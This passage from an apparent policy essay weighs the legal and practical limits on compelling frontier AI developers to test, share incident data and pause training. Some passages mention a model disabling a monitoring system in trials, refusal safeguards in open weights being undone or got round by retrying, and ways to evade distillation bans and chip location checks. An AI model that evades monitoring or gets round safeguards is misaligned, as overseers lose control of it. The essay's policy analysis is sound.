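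The judges treated the company's disclosure of its own emissions as commercial speech because investors could use the figures much like a product warning. They also credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7 to 8 percent when companies had to report them. Congress should therefore collect evidence that AI reporting reduces danger, since a court applying intermediate scrutiny will probably ask for it.

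The financial-risk law failed because it required companies to predict things such as future legislation and damage to their reputation. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) says the court objected to forcing companies to make "subjective, value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject". The state could instead have encouraged voluntary reports or regulated emissions directly.

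That reasoning creates a difficulty for SB 53, which requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. A developer could argue that the chance of losing control of an AI system is as speculative and contested as the effects of climate change. California could reply that the assessment concerds the developer's own product, and that customers want to know whether it is safe. This reply is convincing for measured capabilities and known failures, but weaker for a required discussion of whether AI might end civilisation.

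The climate ruling may not last. It decided only which claims would probably succeed. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports that Judge Mark Bennett would have blocked even the requirement that companies report their own emissions. In his view, information does not become commercial speech just because investors might find it useful. If the Supreme Court agreed with him, many AI reporting duties would face strict scrutiny.

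#### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI's challenge to AB 2013 is the first major test of an AI disclosure law. The law lists 12 topics that a developer's public summary of its training data must cover, including where the data came from, whether they include copyrighted material and when the developer collected them. xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and the next day published a short summary that it said revealed no secrets.

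Judge Jesus Bernal declined to block the law on 4 March 2026. According to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he reasoned that the summaries help customers choose between models, since someone with a medical question might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. He found nothing in the law aimed at influencing the models' answers, and applied intermediate scrutiny. He also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, because the evidence might show that high-level summaries do little to help customers.

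xAI appealed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for the company could also undermine SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. That outcome looked less likely after the hearing on 18 November. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited the drug-pricing and climate decisions.

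If those decisions stand, a federal information pool would be fairly safe constitutionally as long as developers supply facts and officials draw the conclusions. A developer could report that its model disabled a monitoring system in 12 of 400 trials. The agency could then decide how alarming that was and send its own warning to other developers. The Supreme Court suggested a similar solution in *Riley* (1988). It struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers tell donors what share of the money reached charity, but said the state could publish the figures itself.

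### Searches

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses from unreasonable searches. Inspectors usually need the owner's consent or a warrant to enter private offices. They can get an administrative warrant without suspecting the company of a crime, and may only need to show that they chose the company under a reasonable inspection plan.

The warrant requirement has an exception for closely regulated industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a warrantless police search of a Brooklyn junkyard because the state had a substantial interest in preventing car theft, needed surprise inspections to do so, and had limited when and what officers could inspect.

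AI developers probably don't fall within that exception. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court said it had recognised only four such industries: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels, although they were subject to many ordinary regulations. Los Angeles had let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months. The Court struck down the ordinance because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment.

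Congress could argue that a new licensing system made frontier AI a closely regulated industry too. It might win, since AI models can cause more harm than stolen cars, but the law doesn't need to depend on that argument. The agency could instead send a developer a written demand for its test logs and give it five days to object to an administrative judge. If officials feared that the developer would delete the logs, the law could require it to preserve them until the judge ruled. In *Patel* the Court said that police could guard a guest register while they waited for a hearing.

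Evaluators who work inside a company every day, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, would need more justification than inspectors who visit occasionally. Limiting them to work on frontier models and keeping them out of unrelated business files would help justify their access. Information pooling rarely requires anyone to enter an office, and courts generally accept document demands that are relevant and reasonably specific. Checking that a data centre has stopped training may involve a search, although the pause itself is not one.

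### Private bodies with public power

A government might want the AI industry to write its own rules, since developers and their auditors know the technology best. But the Constitution limits how much power Congress can give those developers and auditors over their competitors.

In 1935 Congress passed a law to stabilise the coal industry. If companies that mined more than two-thirds of the coal agreed on maximum working hours with unions representing more than half of the miners, every other company had to follow those limits. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), calling it "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave power to companies that might gain by harming the minority, rather than to disinterested officials.

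A law that let four leading AI developers vote to impose a pause on the fifth would have the same defect. The four might choose a month when their own models were already on sale and the fifth was about to launch.

Congress passed another coal law in 1937. This time boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. Companies that stayed out of the scheme paid a 19.5 percent tax on their sales. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld the law because the industry boards worked under the commission, which set the prices. The oil and gas votes described earlier are similar, since a state commission must approve the unit. An AI agency could likewise ask the Frontier Model Forum to draft testing standards and then decide for itself whether to impose them.

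#### What counts as supervision?

A dispute over horse racing shows how much government supervision of a private regulator a court may require. In a 2020 act, Congress put a private organisation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of rules on doping and track safety. The Federal Trade Commission could reject a rule only if it conflicted with the act. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit ruled that this was not enough, because the commission could neither amend the authority's rules nor review the policy choices behind them, according to *The Fifth Circuit's Holding in National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association* (2025).

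Congress responded by letting the commission "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules, as quoted in the Northern District of Texas' *National Horsemen's Benevolent*. This resolved the Fifth Circuit's concern about rulemaking, but in 2024 the court still objected to the authority's enforcement powers. The Supreme Court told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider after *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which upheld a telephone subsidy programme by six votes to three. The justices also rejected a claim that regulators had given too much power to the private company running the programme, according to TDN's *Supreme Court, Citing Precedent It Just Issued Friday, Remands Three HISA-Related Cases*.

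The Fifth Circuit (2026) reached the same result again on 11 June. It said the test is still whether the private organisation is subordinate to an agency. The court objected that the authority could issue subpoenas, search property, levy fines and seek injunctions "without the FTC's say-so" (quoted in TDN, *Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals Reverses District Court Decision on HISA*). But the Sixth Circuit upheld the act in 2023, and the Eighth did so in 2024. FBT Gibbons expects the dispute to return to the Supreme Court (*Off to the Races*, 2026).

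The other courts' approach seems sensible if the agency can review a fine afterwards and write rules to control how the private body investigates. But Congress doesn't have to rely on that approach, because it can satisfy the Fifth Circuit with little difficulty. There are only about five frontier developers, so an AI agency would have few penalties to approve. It could also approve each of a private standards body's subpoenas and searches in advance. Under bills that rely on licensed private verifiers, the agency should make the final decision on whether a model can go on sale.

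Giving the same powers to a government agency is much easier. Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but courts have accepted very general ones. When the Supreme Court decided *Consumers' Research*, it had not struck down a law for giving an agency too much discretion since 1935. A power to halt models that pose an imminent danger to life would easily meet this standard.

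### Why an old law is weaker than a new one

All of this assumes that Congress has clearly authorised the scheme. When an agency relies on an old or vague law, a company can win by showing that Congress never gave the agency this power, without asking the court to strike down anything.

Under the major questions doctrine, set out in *West Virginia v. EPA*, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to use a very important power. One of the best comparisons with an AI pause is the national ban on evictions during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention relied on a 1944 law that let it take measures to stop disease from spreading between states, such as inspection, fumigation and pest extermination. In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021), the Supreme Court doubted that the law allowed the agency to suspend evictions across most of the country,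 and the ban ended even though the pandemic was real.

The Supreme Court took a similar approach to President Trump's tariffs in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), decided on 20 February. Trump had relied on a 1977 law about economic emergencies, but the justices held by six votes to three that it did not authorise any tariffs, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains.

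Only three of the six justices used the major questions doctrine, according to King, Farah and Clark (2026), in *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*. The other three thought the ordinary meaning of the text was enough. Roberts, one of the three who used the doctrine, also rejected the argument that emergencies and foreign affairs are exempt from it. SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026) describes him as suggesting that courts should be wary when a president relies on a claimed emergency to use powers that belong to Congress. That part of his opinion did not have a majority, so the administration could still argue for an exemption in a later case.

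Courts also defer less to agencies than they used to. They generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law until *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), when the Supreme Court told judges to decide the meaning for themselves.

A president who used the Defense Production Act to stop every large training run for 60 days would probably lose under these rulings. Congress could instead pass a law saying that the Commerce Secretary "may suspend the training of covered models for up to 60 days" after a defined incident. Developers would then have to rely on the constitutional objections, most of which are weaker.

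A new law can still be too vague. The draft SAFE AI Act, for example, needs one extra sentence to make clear that its limits on growth can include a complete halt.

Congress can also write a new law to better withstand constitutional objections. It can warn developers which secrets the agency will share, provide for quick judicial review and hold hearings on the evidence. An agency that reads an old law broadly often can't do these things itself. Clear authority would not excuse an agency's poor reasoning, however, as the first offshore drilling order showed.

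### The objections compared

| Objection | Compelled testing | Compelled pooling | Compelled pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking of property | Weak for tests required for release; stronger if officials keep the weights or use chips without paying | Weak with advance warning; strong for secrets given under a promise of confidentiality | Weak for a few months; stronger after a year |
| Free speech | Weak, unless developers must write forecasts | Weak for facts; fairly strong for opinions about risk | Moderate, and stronger if the danger lies in the model's answers |
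| Unreasonable search | Strong if a developer can't seek review before a penalty; otherwise weak | Weak | Applies only to checks on compliance |
| Private control | Weak if an agency has the final say | Weak if an agency runs the pool | Very strong if rivals can impose the pause; weak if an agency decides |
| Old or vague law | Moderate | Moderate | Very strong |

### How EU law would weigh the same measures

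European judges would ask many of the same questions but combine them differently. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business in Article 16 and property in Article 17. Article 52 allows limits on these rights if they have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact and serve a recognised public purpose. A limit must also be proportionate, meaning that it is suitable for its purpose, goes no further than necessary and does not impose an excessive burden.

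The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted compulsory sharing in *Sky Österreich* (2013). Sky had bought exclusive rights to show certain football matches in Austria. EU law required it to let other broadcasters use extracts of up to 90 seconds in general news programmes, and to charge them no more than the extra cost of providing access. Sky argued that they should also pay a share of what the rights had cost. The court upheld the rule because the extracts were short and limited to general news programmes, and because the public had an interest in receiving information. A duty to share a short incident report at cost should be at least as easy to defend.

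The court also found a burden excessive in *Scarlet Extended* (2011), where a Belgian music-rights society wanted an internet provider to monitor all its customers' traffic for illegal copying, indefinitely and at the provider's expense. The court held that such an order would not fairly balance copyright protection against the provider's freedom to conduct its business or its customers' rights. An AI law that made developers pay for unlimited testing, with no end date and little connection to a particular danger, might fail for similar reasons.

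European officials would probably find it easier than US officials to justify a pause while the risk is uncertain. In March 1996 the European Commission banned exports of British beef after scientists suggested a link between cattle disease and a fatal brain disease in people. Nobody had proved the link, and the ban covered farmers whose cattle were healthy. The European Court of Justice upheld the ban in *United Kingdom v Commission* (1998), saying that authorities need not wait until the seriousness of a health risk is fully apparent. It considered that the ban was an emergency measure and that the Commission had promised to review it as more evidence arrived.

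## What changes when the thing is software that can be copied?

A pause could survive every constitutional challenge and still achieve little if people can run a copy of the paused model somewhere else. Oil regulators don't have this problem, because nobody can copy an oil field or move it to another state. Oil fields and AI models differ in five ways that affect how well compulsion works.

| Property | Oil reservoir | AI model | Effect on compulsion |
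|---|---|---|---|
| Does one party's use deplete it? | Yes | No; any number of people can use the same model or test report | Easier for sharing information, harder for compensating objectors |
| Does it stay in one place? | Yes | No; weights can cross a border over the internet | Harder |
| Can a regulator measure shares? | Roughly, by acreage or thickness of sand | There is no agreed unit | Harder |
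| Can the owner or the state keep outsiders out? | Yes; drilling takes a permit and a visible rig | Only while the weights stay on the developer's servers | Easier for hosted access, much harder for published weights |
| Can a halt be reversed? | Yes; the oil waits underground | A developer can switch a hosted model back on, but may not regain a lost lead | Harder for long pauses |

### Where copying and central control help

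A developer that sends a report on a dangerous flaw to four rivals still has the report, and the copies cost almost nothing. In an oil field, a bigger share for one owner means a smaller share for somebody else, but an AI regulator can give every developer the whole report without having to decide how much each deserves.

Hosted access is also easy to stop. An oil inspector might have to visit dozens of wells to shut down a field, whereas Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for customers all over the world in June and switched it back on in July. A developer that keeps its weights private can also watch for misuse, repair weak safeguards and choose its customers, as Britain's AI Security Institute points out in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

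### No fixed total to divide

A unitisation formula divides a definite amount of oil, even if experts disagree about how much there is. If the field will yield 10 million barrels, a company with a 12 percent share gets 1.2 million, and raising its share to 13 percent takes 100,000 barrels from the others.

AI developers have no such total. Their future revenue depends on prices, on models that don't exist yet and on uses customers haven't thought of. A pause also doesn't produce extra revenue to pay objectors, the way joint drilling can. Its main benefit, a lower chance of disaster, goes mostly to the public, and a regulator can't use a share of it to pay a reluctant company.

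A legislature could cap the total computing power that developers may use for training and give each developer a quota, much as fisheries regulators do with fish. Legislators would have to choose the cap themselves, whereas drilling can show whether an oil field holds 10 million barrels. Quotas based on past use would favour the largest companies, while equal quotas would favour the smallest. A new developer would have no quota unless the law reserved one. The cost of a joint test is much easier to divide, as the pesticide companies do, because everyone can see the bill.

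### Secrets that nobody can take back

Because reports are easy to copy, mistakes are also permanent. If an oil commission miscalculates an owner's share, it can correct the error in the next payment. But if a regulator accidentally shows one developer how another trains its models, a court can award money, but the first developer's engineers will still know what they read.

If test questions leak, developers can train their models on them, deliberately or by accident. A high score is then weak evidence of what a model can do in an unfamiliar situation. A regulator that had spent a year writing two hundred hacking tasks might have to start again.

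Some reports would also help attackers directly. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published an experiment with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet delivered them to users. A fix shows an attacker where the flaw was, and an incident report can do the same. An information pool should therefore send the details first to whoever can repair the flaw, and give everyone else a warning that omits the attack method until the repair is in place.

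#### Training on a rival's answers

Even with only hosted access, a rival can copy some of a model's ability through distillation, which means training its own model on the original's answers. A rival that asked 10 million questions at 2 cents each would spend $200,000 and get a large set of worked examples, though not the original weights and not necessarily every skill.

The developer can ban accounts that ask suspiciously many questions, but the distiller can spread its questions across thousands of accounts and several suppliers. This is a good reason to pool information. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compared their suspicious accounts, they might recognise a campaign that looked like ordinary traffic to each company alone.

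Distillation may copy some skills better than others. American and British government testers jointly examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found it the best open-weight model at offensive hacking but far behind the leading American models. Those models averaged 76.2 percent on a test using 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's engine. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. One plausible reason is that American models refuse many hacking requests, which leaves fewer good answers to copy. If so, safeguards on a hosted model also slow developers who try to copy it.

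### The gun files that stayed online

The hardest case for a regulator is a dangerous file that the public already has. The American government has faced this problem since 2013, when it tried to remove instructions for printing a gun.

Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation, had posted files that let anyone with a 3D printer make gun parts and a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. On 8 May 2013 the State Department asked it to take them down, arguing that posting them where foreigners could download them was an unlicensed export. Defense Distributed complied, but people had already downloaded the Liberator's blueprints 100,000 times in two days, according to a Forbes headline quoted in WRVO's *After 100,000+ Downloads, Group With 3-D Gun Plans Goes Dark* (2013). Its founder, Cody Wilson, told Popular Science (2013), "it's like, I mean, we win." Copies were on Mega, a file-hosting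 service in New Zealand, and on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site.

Defense Distributed later sued for the right to publish without approval. In *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016), the Fifth Circuit noted that all the files were still circulating on other people's sites, but it left the restrictions in place during the lawsuit because of the government's interest in national security.

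#### Was the order pointless?

In 2018 the State Department changed its mind and agreed to let Defense Distributed publish its files. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued to stop the publication, and more states joined later. Defense Distributed replied that nine of the files were already on the internet, so posting them again could do no harm.

Judge Robert Lasnik of the Western District of Washington disagreed and blocked the change in *State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2018). He was not convinced that the nine files were easy to find, and he thought posting them on a well-known site could do harm even if copies already existed in remote corners of the internet. Many other files had never been released, including some that Defense Distributed had yet to develop. He added that the organisation was unlikely to have fought so long for the right to publish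 if publication made no difference.

Lasnik had a good point. A late order can't retrieve the copies, but it can make them harder to find and keep the next version off the internet. Nobody screened the people who downloaded the Liberator in 2013, but pressure from New Jersey later changed how Defense Distributed supplied its files. For a few months in 2018 it mailed drives to customers. According to the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), since 2020 it has screened people who ask for files and sent the files over encrypted connections, and it refuses people outside the United States and unlicensed people in New Jersey. The court ruled for New Jersey in February, and in August Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to take the case.

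#### Recalling a published model

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights on Monday and a regulator discovers on Friday that the model can help someone make a dangerous virus. The regulator could order the developer and the large American hosting sites to remove it, but thousands of people might already have copies, which the developer couldn't monitor or update with new safeguards.

The safeguards already in the model might not last long either. AISI notes that people with access to the weights can often easily reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Its testers also gave hacking tasks to DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. The model occasionally refused, but they got round this by trying again a few times.

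A recall would work a little better for a large AI model than for a pistol. The largest models need several expensive chips to run, so an order to cloud companies would stop many casual users. But a well-funded group could buy its own chips, and a recall would become less effective over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the performance of frontier models within a year.

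Testing therefore matters most before a developer publishes the weights. Yet the White House's voluntary system for reviewing the hacking abilities of certain closed models reportedly did not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Open models need such review more, because a developer can withdraw a closed model after a mistake but can't recall published weights.

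Open weights have benefits that weigh against a total ban. Users can run an open model without sending private data to its developer, and researchers can study it more closely. During the attack by OpenAI's agents in July, Hugging Face used Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks such models can fend off millions of attacks. A critic quoted by The Next Web replies that criminals can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. A compulsory test before publication would preserve most of the benefits, as long as the law let developers release safe models quickly.

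Congress could impose that test on American developers, but Z.ai and Moonshot publish from China. American officials could forbid cloud companies in the United States to offer a Chinese model and punish Americans who used it illegally, but they could not stop the original publication or remove copies in other countries. American developers that moved training abroad would be easier to regulate, because Congress can make laws that apply to American companies overseas. Researchers who left to work for a foreign company would be much harder to control.

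### How long could a domestic pause hold?

If American developers stopped while foreign developers continued, the effect would depend heavily on how far behind the foreign ones were. Open-weight models are a useful measure of that gap because anyone can download them and the leading ones in recent studies come from Chinese companies.

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) compared open-weight and closed models on an index that combines many tests. For each day from January to late May, they found the most recent date when the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The gap averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score higher than the closed one.

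The real lag may be longer. The average score difference was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Edwards and Emberson also point out that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones, and that closed labs don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

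For hacking, AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 had in February. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the lag at six to seven months, using a different index and the newer GLM-5.3.

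These figures can understate how far open models trail the frontier. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Both findings can be right because GLM-5.2 matched the leading models of February but not those of April 2026, when two newly released closed models made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

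#### Six months or eighteen

As a rough calculation, if the leaders stop completely and open models keep improving at the leaders' previous speed, the open models catch up once the pause has lasted as long as the original lag. The table uses lags of four and seven months, plus eight months in case public tests understate the lag and it is really twice the shortest estimate.

| Lag at the start | At the end of a six-month pause | At the end of an 18-month pause |
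|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Open models are 2 months ahead | Open models are 14 months ahead |
| 7 months | Open models are 1 month behind | Open models are 11 months ahead |
| 8 months | Open models are 2 months behind | Open models are 10 months ahead |

A six-month pause would therefore use up most or all of the lead. An 18-month pause would outlast it by nearly a year on any of these estimates.

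The longer pause could also leave defenders with less warning. Suppose the leaders would have reached a dangerous hacking ability six months from now. With a lag of four to seven months, open models would reach it in 10 to 13 months. Without a pause, defenders could use the closed models during that lag to find and repair weaknesses. If American developers paused for 18 months, the ability would still arrive in 10 to 13 months, but first in a model that anyone could download.

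This calculation assumes that the followers' speed doesn't depend on the leaders, which is probably wrong. Followers learn from the leaders' published ideas and can distil their models. If the leaders stopped, followers could keep copying today's models but would have no better ones to copy. Once they caught up, they might slow down considerably, because they would have to make the next advance themselves, which is usually harder than repeating one that somebody else has shown to be possible.

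But a pause could also speed up the followers. Customers and researchers might move to companies that were still making progress, and a foreign government might see a chance to take the lead. Foreign developers might even train on chips rented from paused American developers, so a pause law would need to forbid that. On balance, a pause would probably slow the followers, but nobody has tested this, and a government would be unwise to plan on an 18-month pause because of it.

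A short pause looks much more practical. By all these estimates, a pause of two or three months would use up only part of the lead, and officials could end it early if foreign releases showed the gap closing faster than expected. An agreement with China would allow a longer pause than any extra American rule could, because the Chinese government could restrain the companies that publish the leading open models.

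### Enforcing a pause through chips

The hardware used to train models is much more like an oil field than the models themselves are. A chip working on one company's model can't work on another's at the same time. Regulators can count chips, and a data centre full of them is hard to move. A cloud company can lock out a customer and restore access when a pause ends.

Frontier training also needs a lot of hardware. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law and several of the bills in Congress, would keep about 32,000 chips busy for 90 days, if each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 percent of that in practice. That many chips would be hard to hide, and they would use tens of megawatts of electricity.

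To enforce a pause, a regulator would first need a register of large data centres and the companies that control them. When the pause began, it could order cloud companies to suspend large training jobs for the developers covered. A developer that rents its chips would then have trouble cheating, because its supplier would also have to break the law. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI run their own large data centres, so inspectors would have to examine computer logs there and compare them with electricity use. Employees who reported violations might be at least as useful, since a frontier training run involves many people.

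#### What reports and location checks can detect

Governments have already considered parts of this system. President Biden's now-revoked 2023 order asked for reports on computing clusters as well as on models. A cluster counted if it was in a single data centre and could perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to 100,000 of the chips in the example. A company could have completed a run of 10²⁶ operations in three months on a cluster a third of that size. It would still have had to report the model, but officials would have had no report on the cluster to check it against.

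In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report some of those customers' large training runs. The rule could reveal a Chinese developer that rented chips in Virginia under its own name. It would be less useful against one that worked through an American shell company or divided the job among several suppliers, each seeing only a small part.

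The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have some means of verifying their location. One method is to send a chip a coded message from a server in a known place and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply comes back in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make the signal travel faster.

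A check like this could reveal that chips sold to a company in Malaysia had gone to another region or had stopped responding, but it couldn't prove where the unresponsive chips were. It would also fail if someone extracted the secret code that identifies a chip and put it in another device near the server. And a foreign developer can use a chip over the internet while it stays where its owner promised.

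The main difficulty in enforcing a domestic pause is finding out what the chips are being used for. A data centre uses a lot of electricity whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Some modern training looks even more like ordinary use from outside, because it consists largely of a model producing answers and being rewarded for the good ones. A developer could also divide a training run among several data centres. Inspectors with access to the logs could detect much of this, but satellite photographs or electricity bills would not be enough.

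#### The case against relying on hardware

Sceptics of hardware enforcement argue that the computing power needed for a dangerous model keeps falling. Data published by Edwards and Emberson support this. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, on a speculative estimate. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released six months later, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ and scored slightly higher. If these estimates are roughly right, Moonshot reached the same level with about a ninetieth of the computing power.

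At the speed assumed earlier, fewer than 2,000 chips could train Kimi K2.5 in 90 days. Its training run was also far below the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations and even the European one of 10²⁵. A regulator could lower the threshold, but then it would have to monitor many more companies, including some with no interest in frontier models. Modifying published weights takes far less computing power than training a model, so a chip register would probably miss it.

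Sceptics also worry about the controls themselves. Nvidia, whose chips most frontier developers use, argued in August 2025 that kill switches or backdoors in chips would help hackers and hostile actors. A government that could remotely disable every advanced chip would have a dangerous amount of power, and a thief who stole its codes could shut down hospitals and banks. Foreign buyers might choose chips from countries without such controls. Most chips already in use would lack these controls.

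These arguments, especially the one about falling computing needs, are strong against permanent control through hardware but weaker against a pause of a few months that applies to about five companies. Kimi K2.5 reached a level that the leaders had already passed, and a leading developer would probably still need a very large training run to go beyond today's frontier. The regulator would know which companies to watch, and it could rely on cloud accounts, logs and inspectors without putting a kill switch in any chip. Each extra month would make the pause harder to enforce, because more developers could do the same work with fewer chips.
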